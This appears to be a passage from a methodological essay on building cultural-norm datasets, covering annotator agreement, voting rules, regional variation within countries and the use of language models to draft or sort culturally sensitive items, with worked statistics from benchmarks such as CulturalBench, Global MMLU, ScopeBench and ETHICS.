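Even well-chosen annotators can only answer the question they are asked, so asking whether a norm is accurate doesn't establish whether it is informative. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked people from China, India, Iran and the United States to read plots of films from their own country and write down the norms involved. GPT-4 wrote norms for the same plots. For each norm, five other people from that country then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 and how specific it was to their culture, and said whether it reinforced a stereotype.

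GPT-4's norms had an average accuracy of at least 3.8 in all four countries. They scored the same as the human-written norms for India and Iran, 0.1 points higher for the United States and 0.2 points lower for China. But people in all four countries found GPT-4's norms less specific to their culture. GPT-4 may have scored well partly because it wrote norms that almost anyone would accept. A builder who asks annotators only whether a norm is accurate could therefore approve a dataset that contains little about the culture it is supposed to cover.

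The human-written norms were also more stereotypical. Ratings for stereotyping and cultural specificity were correlated (0.46), so deleting every norm that annotators call stereotypical will tend to remove the more culturally specific ones too. It would be better to ask about accuracy, specificity and stereotyping separately, as Liu and colleagues did, and look at the answers together.

The annotators had lived in their home country for at least five of the previous 15 years, but those hired through the study's recruitment platform now lived in English-speaking countries. The researchers first showed them pictures of things such as flags, historical sites and festivals to bring their home culture to mind. This may have helped, but it could also have steered them towards an official image of their country.

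Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could predict these judgements. When told to answer as someone with a Chinese background, it was most likely to disagree that "It is bad to work all of the time", whereas the Chinese annotators moderately agreed. It predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors should not live alone, but the Iranian annotators were divided, so a dataset builder who used GPT-4 instead of them would have missed their disagreement.

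### Correcting a machine's draft

Checking a draft is quicker than labelling from scratch. In a pilot for VideoNorms, annotators who had to identify the norms in a clip themselves took too long and often disagreed, because a scene can involve many norms. Varimalla and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro write a draft for each clip. Each draft contained a norm, a judgement of whether the character had followed it, and evidence from the dialogue and body language. The annotators then corrected or confirmed each part, adding a brief explanation.

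| | American shows | Chinese shows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draft entries that annotators changed, by show | 18–26% | 42–53% |
| Items on which all three annotators agreed | 54.0% | 14.2% |
| Items on which two agreed | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Items on which all three differed | 8.2% | 40.8% |
| Kappa for whether the character followed the norm, by show | 0.59–0.76 | 0.59–0.73 |

The check caught a lot, especially in the Chinese drafts. Kappa doesn't show the difference between the countries, because Varimalla and colleagues calculated it only where annotators already agreed on which norm was involved. Anyone who looked only at the kappa row would think the two sets of labels were equally reliable.

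If Gemini leaves a Chinese norm out of the draft, the annotators never see it, so this kind of check can't find what is missing. The paper acknowledges this limitation and describes the dataset as focusing on correctness rather than covering every possible norm.

Annotators may also defer to the draft, as the paper acknowledges. The Chinese annotators didn't approve everything, since they changed about half of what they saw. The American annotators changed a smaller share, which could mean that the drafts were better or that the annotators trusted them more.

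Even moderate deference to a draft label can make the final labels much less accurate. Suppose a draft is wrong, and each annotator has an 80% chance of giving the right label without seeing it but only a 40% chance after seeing it. The chance that at least two of three annotators are right falls from 90% to 35%. In 22% of cases, all three approve the error, so it enters the dataset with unanimous agreement. Builders can measure this effect by hiding the draft's verdict from some annotators, or by planting drafts known to be wrong and counting how many the annotators approve.

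### What "unsure" can reveal

CulturalBench let annotators answer that they did not know or that a question had no correct option. They could also choose several answers, for example because people in China use both spoons and chopsticks. In the final dataset, 142 of the 1,696 questions have more than one correct answer. NormViz offered only "appropriate", "inappropriate" and "benign", so some of the "benign" labels may come from annotators who had never heard of the norm, as with "neutral" in GoEmotions.

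A recent dataset suggests that an "unsure" option reveals missing knowledge better than it reveals disagreement between annotators. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had three local annotators each in India, Kenya and Nigeria label 3,200 YouTube comments from their country. The annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if it did, labelled the reference negative, positive, neutral or "unsure". Only 17 of the comments about gender had at least two votes for "unsure". On another 362, at least two annotators agreed that the comment was about gender, but no two agreed on whether it was negative, positive or neutral.

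Nigeria accounted for 306 of those 362 comments. Some were short remarks such as "man must hustle", which one person may read as a description and another as a stereotype about men. Koch and colleagues treat these different readings as real ambiguity rather than error. Language may also have contributed, since the Nigerian comments included English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, and few people know all five well.

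The annotators saw only the text of each comment and did not have to explain their labels. Written reasons would have helped separate differences of opinion from misunderstandings. Of the four norm datasets, VideoNorms used reasons most systematically, asking annotators to explain each change or confirmation.

### How much three or five people can establish

Most of these projects used three to five judgements per item. That is enough to catch an obvious mistake about a norm that almost everyone in the culture knows, but too few to tell whether most people support a contested norm.

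Suppose 60% of a population hold a norm, and a builder asks three people chosen at random whether they hold it. The norm passes if at least two say yes, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The panel therefore keeps the norm about 65% of the time and rejects it about 35% of the time. Requiring four of five people to agree, as CulturalBench does, changes the chances considerably:

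| Share of population that holds the norm | Chance of passing if two of three must agree | Chance of passing if four of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 9% |
| 60% | 65% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 99% | 98% |

The stricter four-of-five rule keeps out most norms that only a minority hold, but it also rejects many that a majority hold. How often each mistake happens depends on the mix of candidate norms. If their support is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 19% of the norms the two-of-three rule keeps have only minority support, and 19% of those it rejects have majority support. With the four-of-five rule, these figures are 6% and 28%.

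Voting can therefore keep a contested norm or reject a common one. The right rule depends on the dataset's purpose. A test of how accurately models answer questions about a culture needs answers that people from that culture would seldom dispute, so CulturalBench's strict rule makes sense. A collection meant to describe how people in a country live would lose too many norms under that rule. It could keep more of them and publish the votes for each, so that users can distinguish a norm that passed three to none from one that passed two to one.

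These figures also hold only if the annotators are a random sample of the population, which workers on an online platform are not. If 60% of people in a country hold a norm but only 40% of its Prolific users do, a panel of three Prolific users will keep it 35% of the time. A larger panel from the same platform would reject it more often.

### Reviewing what was rejected

NormViz kept 3,272 of its 8,456 candidate pairs, or 39%. A pair could fail because an image didn't match its description, the annotators had no majority, the two images concerned different norms, or both images had the same label. Even if three annotators agreed that both images showed offensive behaviour, the pair would fail, so the other 5,184 pairs didn't necessarily show doubtful norms. Without a count for each reason, the rejections are weak evidence of how often insiders disagreed.

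CulturalBench shows why rejected items are worth checking. Just over half of its roughly 3,000 candidate questions passed. For the United States and the United Kingdom, Chiu and colleagues took rejected questions that had mostly drawn the answer "I don't have knowledge" and sent them to more specific groups. Questions about Welsh customs, for example, went to people living in Wales. Those questions had failed because the first panel did not know the customs, not because it disputed them.

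When only two of the three annotators agreed on an item, VideoNorms had two more people judge it, and the item passed if four of the five then agreed. All three original annotators had agreed on only 71 of the 500 Chinese items, yet the final benchmark contains 269, so at least 198 must have passed because of the additional judgements. The roughly 204 Chinese items on which all three annotators differed got no further judgements. Some of those drafts may have been too poor to use, but others may have come from scenes with several reasonable interpretations.

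Koch and colleagues keep unresolved comments in the dataset, flag them and include every annotator's individual label. This takes almost no extra work, and it lets later users decide whether to drop the comments, seek more opinions or study the disagreement.

### Differences within a country

The Welsh questions are one example of a wider problem with recruiting by country. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem in India by asking five people from each of five regions (north, south, east, west and centre) the same 611 open-ended questions about everyday life. All of them had spent most of their lives in their region. A region's answer counted only if at least four of its five people gave equivalent answers.

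All five regions had such an answer to 132 questions, and the answers matched on 52 of them, or 39.4%. New parents typically receive jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west. The main season for discounts is Diwali in most regions but Durga Puja in the east. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions for which both had such an answer. Agreement across all five was highest on traffic and transport and lowest on festivals and rituals.

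The 39.4% figure probably exaggerates regional differences somewhat. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations, and such mismatches are more likely with open questions than with a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". But the figure doesn't capture disagreement within regions, because it excludes the 479 questions on which at least one region had no agreed answer.

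The panels gave conflicting answers to 61% of the questions that all five could answer, and small panel sizes don't seem to explain most of this. If there were no regional differences, and 70% of people everywhere gave one answer and 30% another, chance would produce conflicting answers to about a quarter of these questions. If 80% gave the same answer, this would fall to under 5%.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks and argue that many confuse countries with cultures. However, they mark only six for this fault in their table, and NormAd and CulturalBench are not among them, although both organise their material by country. They mark 16, including NormAd and CulturalBench, for letting a few annotators represent a whole group. The review is a qualitative critique of hand-picked benchmarks, so these counts don't show how common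 either fault is in general.

Dataset builders reply that recruitment platforms limit which groups they can select. Chiu and colleagues say they could not select more specific groups for most places outside the United States and the United Kingdom. Yerukola and colleagues add that people in a country share a history and much lived experience, which makes nationality a reasonable starting point. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly agree, and would keep nationality as one layer alongside local and transnational ties.

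The reply is fair about platform filters, but builders can also ask people where they have lived. Madhusudan and colleagues recruited their regional panels on Prolific too, and needed only 25 people for the whole of India. The number of people available is a harder limit. Prolific had fewer than 30 active annotators in Bangladesh, so Chiu and colleagues could recruit only five to check the questions about Bangladesh. Five regional panels of five people each would have needed nearly every Bangladeshi on the platform. In such places, a builder who wants regional panels has to recruit locally, as *CULEMO* did for Amharic speakers.

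## Sorting items into culture-dependent and culturally stable

Where local annotators are scarce, as in Bangladesh, a dataset builder has good reason not to use the annotators' time on items that anyone could label. If the builder knew in advance which items were culture-dependent, local annotators could concentrate on those.

Researchers have sorted items by what knowledge they require, by how people from different cultures voted on them, and by who a norm is supposed to apply to. They use similar labels, such as "culturally sensitive" or "universal", but the labels mean different things under each method, so the same item can be culture-dependent by one method and stable by another.

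### By the knowledge an item needs

MMLU is a collection of English multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to US history. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how many MMLU questions assume knowledge of a particular culture. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and at least three of their 200 annotators reviewed each one.

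The annotators decided whether a correct answer depended on any of three kinds of knowledge:

- cultural knowledge, such as a group's beliefs, customs or art
- regional knowledge, such as the landmarks or environment of a place
- dialect knowledge, such as slang or idioms that only some English speakers use

A question received a tag if at least half of its annotators chose that tag, so two out of four were enough. Singh and colleagues counted a question with any of these tags as culturally sensitive and the rest as culturally agnostic. By this rule, 792 questions, or 28%, were culture-dependent. About 55% of those needed only regional knowledge and 33% only cultural knowledge, while most of the others needed both. The share varied enormously between subjects:

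| Subject group | Questions reviewed | Culture-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 68% |
| Other (such as general knowledge) | 100 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 2% |

The sample contains 50 questions from every subject, regardless of the subject's size, so the 28% is an average over subjects. The share of all the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU could be higher or lower.

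Among the questions with a single regional tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe, and 86.5% of those with a single culture tag concerned Western culture. This makes the method sensitive to who does the sorting, because people who grew up in the United States may not notice when a question requires knowledge of that country.

Tags for required knowledge can identify items that outsiders are likely to get wrong, but they are not designed to identify those on which informed people disagree. For example, every sampled question in the subject Moral Scenarios contained a cultural or regional reference, because the instructions ask about moral standards in the US. The answer is therefore a fact about Americans that someone in Kenya could learn. If the instructions didn't mention the US, the question would ask for the reader's own moral judgement. It might then need no special knowledge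 and get no tag, even though informed people from different cultures could well answer it differently.

The tags also describe only the English originals. Singh and colleagues copied the tags to the versions in 41 other languages, where a translated phrase may be harder or easier to understand.

### By how different cultures voted

Saakyan and colleagues used regressions to measure how far culture predicts ratings in general. They also looked for the individual items it affects, to find those that would be labelled safe if annotators from one part of the world were missing.

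They divided countries into four quadrants using the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. They then scored each item as follows:

1. For each quadrant, count the votes and the number of "unsafe" votes. On most graded scales, any rating above the lowest counts as unsafe.
2. Leave out any quadrant with fewer than three votes, or whose voters all belong to one gender, age group or ethnicity.
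3. For each remaining quadrant, calculate H, the probability that most people in that quadrant would consider the item unsafe.
4. Multiply each quadrant's H by (1 − H) for every other quadrant. The result, S, is the probability that this quadrant alone would consider the item unsafe.
5. Classify the item as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. If only one quadrant has enough votes, set S to zero.

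Step 3 treats every share of "unsafe" opinion from 0 to 100% as equally likely before anyone votes. After k "unsafe" votes out of n, the share follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and H is the probability that it exceeds one half. H equals the chance of getting at most k heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is easy to work out by hand.

One comment in *D3CODE* calls something disgusting and asks how long the Roman Catholic Church will take "to wise up". None of the eight annotators from the secular, self-expression quadrant marked it as offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. Using just these two quadrants:

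H (traditional) = chance of at most 5 heads in 6 tosses = 63/64 = 0.984

H (secular) = chance of 0 heads in 9 tosses = 1/512 = 0.002

S (traditional) = 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.982

The comment is therefore culturally sensitive by a wide margin. A CREHate post that cheers on Uganda for fighting homosexuality has a less extreme split. Eleven of 15 annotators from the secular, self-expression quadrant called it hateful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant. This gives S = 0.96 × 0.89 = 0.86. If three of five people in one quadrant and two of five in another call an item unsafe, the quadrants' majority labels differ, but S is only 0.43, so the narrowest splits do not count.

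Saakyan and colleagues applied the score to six datasets:

| Dataset | Items compared | Sensitive if S must exceed 0.5 | Sensitive if S must exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% |
| *D3CODE* | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 10.5% | 3.4% |

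The average weights *NLPositionality* and *D3CODE* equally, although the 11.1% from *NLPositionality* is one item out of nine. Pooling all the items gives a similar figure, about 11.5%.

The rate of roughly 10% probably includes many items on which the quadrants don't really differ. Suppose two quadrants hold exactly the same views, and five people from each vote on an item. This table shows how often chance alone would make the item look culturally sensitive:

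| Share of people in both quadrants who consider the item unsafe | S above 0.5 by chance | S above 0.7 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 7% |

The calculation is a simplification, since the real datasets have up to four quadrants and panels of different sizes. But it shows that raising the threshold to 0.7 removes most of the chance results, along with some real differences that so few votes can't establish. More than half of the sensitive items pass the stricter threshold in DICES-990, which has about 52 annotators per item, compared with fewer than a quarter in CREHate, which has about 26. This is consistent with chance playing a bigger part in small panels, although large panels also push S closer to 0 or 1 for items with a real difference.

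The score also misses some disagreements. If two quadrants consider an item unsafe and the other two consider it safe, S is low for all four because no quadrant differs from all the others. Saakyan and colleagues warn that a single quadrant can group countries with very different values, such as those in the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. The 10% is therefore a rough estimate of one kind of disagreement, and the share of all culture-dependent items could be higher or lower.

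The score is more useful for showing whose objections a dataset would lose. In *D3CODE*, annotators from the traditional, survival quadrant were the only ones to object to 289 of the 485 sensitive items. In DICES-990, which has annotators from only two quadrants, they were the only ones to object to 107 of 130. A builder who recruited nobody from the countries in that quadrant would label most of these items safe.

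### By whom a norm is supposed to bind

Liang and colleagues sorted norms for ScopeBench by declared scope, as either universal (binding everyone) or specific (binding only members of a particular culture). They based each norm's proposed label on its source. Candidate universal norms came from human-rights documents, medical ethics standards, theories of values, and datasets about AI safety and ethics. Candidate specific norms came from a survey of people in 49 countries and from existing collections of cultural norms.

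Three annotators then saw each norm with its source and proposed label, and said whether they agreed with the label. Liang and colleagues kept a norm if at least two agreed. They kept 3,323 of 4,345 candidates, of which 975 were universal and 2,348 specific.

Liang and colleagues describe universal norms in two different ways. Under their main definition, no cultural context exempts anyone from a universal norm. This is a moral or legal claim, and it can be true of a norm that many people reject. But the annotators' questionnaire described a universal norm as one that is "broadly recognized and upheld across different cultures", which is a factual claim about what people accept.

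The two definitions can classify the same item differently. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women, one of the sources, requires equal rights for husbands and wives, so equality in marriage counts as universal on its authority. But several governments ratified the convention with reservations about its article on marriage, so it is doubtful whether people everywhere accept such equality. Conversely, people in nearly every society probably expect a guest to greet the host, though no treaty requires it.

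The sources of the universal norms also vary in authority. Human-rights documents supplied only 176 of the 975 norms. Datasets about AI safety and ethics supplied 647, or about two-thirds, including 113 from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Another 156 came from Social Chemistry 101, one of the datasets that AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise for treating majority votes about morals as the truth. Those 156 norms rest on the judgments of earlier annotators, whose cultural assumptions may have affected what they wrote or approved.

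The better definition depends on the purpose. A developer may want a chatbot to oppose torture even where most people approve of it, and a treaty is a reasonable basis for that decision. But a dataset builder choosing which labels don't need a cross-cultural check has to predict whether informed people in each culture would give the same label, and authority is a poor predictor of that.

### What happened to the unclear norms

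The review removed 1,022 candidate norms, or 23.5%. A norm was removed only if at least two of the three annotators rejected its proposed label. Because they could choose only "agree" or "disagree", this amounts to a majority for the opposite label. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe the removed norms as ambiguous ones on which the annotators could not reach agreement.

The votes on the norms that passed also cast doubt on this description. All three annotators agreed on 3,238 of these norms and split on only 85. If the rejected norms had been close calls, about as many norms should have passed with two votes as failed with one. All three annotators therefore probably voted against most of the rejected norms, which would mean that the source was often a bad guide to a norm's scope. Outsiders can't check this because the released voting record covers only the norms that passed.

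Liang and colleagues examined a random sample of the rejected norms and found that the borderline cases often combined a widely shared value with a local way of expressing it, as in customs of hospitality, respect for family, and food etiquette connected with religion. The Egyptian rule about leaving a little food on the plate is one such norm. Guests in most societies want to show that their hosts have been generous, but an empty plate conveys this in some places and the opposite in others.

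They regard removing such norms as a strength, since a choice between two labels can't represent them. Removing them does make the remaining labels cleaner, but it also makes ScopeBench easier than the sorting a dataset builder would have to do, because ordinary etiquette is full of such norms. The best model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted 98.1% of the remaining norms correctly. If it had sorted only half of the rejected norms correctly, its accuracy over all 4,345 candidates would have been about 87%.

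A third label, for values that cultures share but express differently, would have kept these norms in the dataset. A dataset builder could then ask people from many cultures to check the value, and people from the relevant culture to check how it is expressed there.

### How the three methods differ

These examples show how far the methods can diverge:

| Item | Needs local knowledge? | Would votes differ between cultures? | Declared universal? |
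|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of chopsticks upright in rice in China | Yes | Only if some annotators know the custom | No |
| An exam question on US accounting rules | Yes | Probably not among people who know the rules | Not a norm |
| The comment about the Catholic Church | Very little | Yes | Not a norm |
| "Husbands and wives should have equal rights" | No | Probably | Yes |
| "Nobody should be tortured" | No | Perhaps a little | Yes |

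Sorting by knowledge is the best of the three for finding labels that may be wrong because the annotator lacked information. It also works before anyone has collected labels from several cultures. But it would classify the comment about the Catholic Church as culturally stable.

Sorting by votes finds that comment only after several cultures have labelled it, so it can't save the expense of collecting those labels. Like other statistical tests, it also misses mistakes that every panel makes and can't distinguish ignorance from disagreement.

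To catch both kinds of problem, a builder could treat an item as stable only if it needs no special knowledge and a trial with several cultures shows no sign of disagreement. Declared scope adds little to this decision but matters later, when a developer decides how a model should behave.

### How consistently people sort

Sorting by knowledge relies on human judgement, so its value depends partly on whether different people would sort the items the same way. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested this on questions from exams, quizzes and citizenship tests that were originally written in five languages, not translated from English. For each language, three native-speaking professional annotators independently judged whether each of 100 questions was culturally sensitive.

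| Language | Sensitive by majority vote | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 22% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Danish | 97% | 84% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Swedish | 59% | 83% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Lithuanian | 66% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian | 75% | 65% | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The annotators all agreed on between 65% and 91% of the questions, depending on the language. The Danish result looks contradictory, because agreement was the second highest by one measure and by far the lowest by another. The Danish questions came from tests for citizenship and residence permits, so almost all of them needed knowledge of Denmark, and 277 of the 300 individual votes were for "sensitive". A randomly chosen pair of annotators agreed on 89.3% of the questions. Kappa compares this with the agreement expected if each vote had a 277/300 = 0.923 chance of being "sensitive":

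A_e = 0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858

kappa = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.25

With so much agreement expected by chance, there is little room to do better. Gwet's AC1 uses the same general formula but a different estimate of chance. For two categories, the estimate is highest when annotators use both equally often and falls towards zero when they use only one:

A_e = 2 × 0.923 × 0.077 = 0.142

AC1 = (0.893 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142) = 0.88

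Thellmann and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this imbalance between the categories. They are right that it doesn't mean the annotators disagreed about most questions. But it does reflect how seldom they agreed on which questions in the Danish citizenship test were culturally agnostic. The published counts imply that all three agreed on only two of the 18 questions that at least one of them considered agnostic. The high AC1 therefore overstates how reliably a builder could use these labels to pick out the stable items.

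The annotators also found it harder to say why a question was sensitive. When they had to choose between cultural, regional, dialect and no special knowledge, all three agreed on only 269 of the 500 questions. On another 23, all three gave different answers.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, found a similar pattern when they tagged texts that developers use to train language models. Three people tagged a sample in each of six languages, with Chinese split into its simplified and traditional scripts. Their agreement on what kind of cultural content a text had, if any, ranged from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement on geographic location was higher in every language except Korean, and ranged from 0.47 in Korean to 0.94 in traditional Chinese.

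Showing annotators a proposed label may make the sorting look more reliable than it is, as with the machine-written drafts in VideoNorms. The three ScopeBench annotators who saw the proposed labels were unanimous on 97.4% of the norms that passed. Two people who relabelled 100 of those norms from scratch had a kappa of 0.78. With an even split between universal and specific norms, that means they agreed on about 89. Part of the difference arises because the first annotators' votes determined which norms passed, but seeing the label and its source probably also made them more likely to agree.

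### How well language models sort

Having people sort every item is expensive, so Thellmann and colleagues tried using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead. They wrote detailed instructions and refined them on part of a Global MMLU subset with equal numbers of culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions. The refinements addressed cues the model had missed, such as miles and pounds, idioms like "blue-collar" and terms from Western philosophy. They compared the model's labels with human labels on the rest of that subset and on the 500 questions in the five Nordic and Baltic languages.

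| Questions | Number | Sensitive questions found | Agnostic questions found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English (Global MMLU) | 217 | 61.7% | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| Written in the five other languages | 500 | 96.2% | 80.7% | 90.6% |

GPT-5.2 missed more than a third of the culture-dependent questions in the English set but almost none in the other languages. One likely reason is that questions about Norwegian television or Danish elections are obviously local, whereas an American assumption in an English question can pass for general knowledge. The human labels for the English set may also be less reliable. Annotators agreed unanimously on the type of knowledge needed for only 36% of the 400 questions from which the English set was drawn.

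The errors matter most if a builder uses the model to select stable items. In the English set, about 31% of the questions that GPT-5.2 sorted as agnostic were sensitive according to the human labels. That figure is higher than it would usually be because about half the set was sensitive. If 28% were sensitive, as in the full Global MMLU sample, it would be about 15%. In the other five languages, the figure was about 8%. A model's list of stable items is therefore likely to contain many American questions, the most common kind of culture-dependent question in MMLU.

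ScopeBench shows how much the choice of model matters. Liang and colleagues asked 21 models to sort the norms. No model labelled more than 8% of the specific norms universal, but the share of universal norms labelled specific ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. They interpret the latter error as a failure to uphold universal protections. The instructions may have contributed, because they defined a universal norm as one that applies across most human societies. If "applies" is read as describing how people actually behave, a model could reasonably label a norm specific because some societies don't follow it.

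### Using models in place of annotators

Sorting by votes would be much cheaper if a model could predict how each culture would vote. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B on the quadrants' judgements, and asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as people from each quadrant would.

They measured success by F1, the score Pang and colleagues used for their video game labels. F1 can be high even for a model that has learned nothing. If 60% of items are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" finds all the unsafe items and is right 60% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

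The four models beat this baseline on CREHate and DICES-990. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, they matched the baseline or did worse for the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace annotators from different cultures. That is sound advice for these models, but all four were small, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the most capable models of late 2026.

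Models did somewhat better at picking out items for people to check. Saakyan and colleagues trained the two smaller models to distinguish the 485 culturally sensitive items in *D3CODE* from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Since half of the items were sensitive, a model that labelled every item sensitive would have scored 0.67. Gemma's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but DeBERTa's was not (p = 0.071). Some of the 485 sensitive items had probably been classified that way by chance, which would limit how well any model could do.

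An F1 of 0.72 is less useful in a real dataset, where sensitive items are rarer. Suppose a model finds 72% of the sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of the safe ones, which would give this score on the balanced test. If 11% of a dataset's items are sensitive, the model will flag about a third of the dataset, and about a quarter of the flagged items will be sensitive, roughly twice the rate in a random selection. But the model will miss the other 28% of the sensitive items.

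A model trained to recognise culturally sensitive items also did better than chance at recognising items that everyone considers unsafe, so the flagged items would probably include many of those too. But models trained only to separate clearly safe from clearly unsafe content could not identify the culturally sensitive items, so a builder can't rely on an ordinary toxicity classifier to find them.

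A model trained to find sensitive items in D3CODE also could not find them in CREHate or DICES-990. Before using such a model on a new dataset, a builder would therefore need people from several cultures to label some of its items as training examples.

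## What is gained and lost by validating only the stable items

A dataset builder who has sorted the items by cultural stability, even roughly, can validate the stable ones and drop the rest. This costs less than full validation, and the builder doesn't have to decide whose morals a label should follow. It also changes what the dataset covers, sometimes drastically.

### The case for keeping only stable items

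Most training and testing software needs a single reference label per item. For a culturally stable item, that label is the answer informed people from any of the cultures would give, so the builder can defend it to all of them. A contested item, such as a question about capital punishment, has no such label, and leaving it out at least avoids presenting a majority opinion as the truth.

Validating only the stable items can greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose a dataset for ten cultures has 1,000 items, 300 of them culture-dependent. Full validation with three annotators per culture takes 30,000 judgements, while checking only the 700 stable items takes 21,000. If those items really are stable, annotators from any two of the cultures are enough, which reduces the total to 4,200. That last reduction depends on sorting the items accurately, though, and when GPT-5.2 sorted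 MMLU questions, roughly one in seven of those it listed as stable would have been culture-dependent.

Scores on stable items are also easier to compare across languages. If a model gets 80% on the English version of a test and 65% on the Swahili version, its developer wants to know whether the model's Swahili is weak. With stable items, the right answers are the same in both versions, so the gap must come from the language or the translation. With culture-dependent items, some of the gap may also come from answers that Swahili speakers would accept but that aren't in the answer key.

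### How ETHICS avoided disagreement

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) followed much the same plan in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. To test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgements, they built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense examples, a narrator describes doing something, and the label records whether the narrator clearly should not have done it.

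They kept disagreement out at several stages:

- They avoided asking for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.
- They collected data only from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.
- Five other workers relabelled each short commonsense scenario, and it stayed in only if at least four of them agreed.
- They took longer stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. A story needed at least 100 votes, with 95% or more on one side, and they removed highly political or sexual ones.
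- They put the standard test set through a further round of checks for consensus.

Ten MTurk workers in India then relabelled each short commonsense item in the test set. Their majority vote matched the existing label on 93.9% of the items. The way workers wrote the scenarios suggests that about half of the labels were "wrong" and half "not wrong", which would give a kappa of about 0.88. In CREHate, which involves a very different task, the labels from any two countries matched on an average of 78.8% of the posts. Careful selection can evidently produce moral labels that people in another country mostly accept.

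The remaining 6.1% is harder to interpret. In the main text, Hendrycks and colleagues take it as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, but in the appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. Nobody asked the Indian workers for their reasons, and there was no second American panel for comparison. Settling ties at random will also have added a few mismatches. So 6.1% is best read as a rough upper limit on how many of these majority labels differ because of culture.

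### What the Indian annotators never saw

The 93.9% agreement covers only scenarios that had already passed the filters. The Indian workers couldn't disagree about mercy killing, because nobody had written scenarios about it. They also didn't see the scenarios that the first annotators had disagreed on, which are the most likely to get a different label elsewhere. They didn't relabel the long Reddit stories or the other four parts of the dataset, one of which ranks situations by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States.

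If the votes had removed a fifth of the scenarios, and the Indian majority had matched only 60% of the labels on those, agreement over the whole collection would have been 0.8 × 93.9% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 87%. The match on the removed scenarios could just as well have been 90% or 30%, because the published 93.9% covers only the scenarios that were kept.

Some local norms also pass the filters. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, repeated the ETHICS method with Japanese crowdworkers and collected about 78,000 examples. Three or four workers checked each label, and the researchers excluded examples on which the workers split. In one scenario that passed with the label "unacceptable", a person sings the theme song of *Anpanman*, a cartoon for young children, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony. In another, a parent takes a child to practise the flutter kick at a public bath,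 which someone who has never been to one in Japan could easily mistake for a swimming pool.

A vote within one country therefore removes the norms that people there disagree about but keeps those they all take for granted. ETHICS probably contains some norms that Americans take for granted. Relabelling in India was a good way to find them, and some of the 6.1% may reflect such norms.

A dataset of clear cases also can't test whether a model is less certain about unclear ones. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 contentious Reddit stories on which the votes were split between 40% and 60%. They measured how often a model was less certain about a contentious story than about a clear one. Guessing would give 50%, and the three models they tested scored 56%, 58% and 69%. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment was possible only because the team had kept some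 stories on which voters disagreed.

### French annotators and borrowed norms

*HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) checked a set of moral norms in a second country more directly. It started from Moral Stories, a set of 12,000 short stories in English. Each story pairs a norm, such as that it is hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls, with one action that follows it and one that breaks it. GPT-3.5 translated the stories and adapted them to France, so that John became Jean and his one-dollar tip became a euro.

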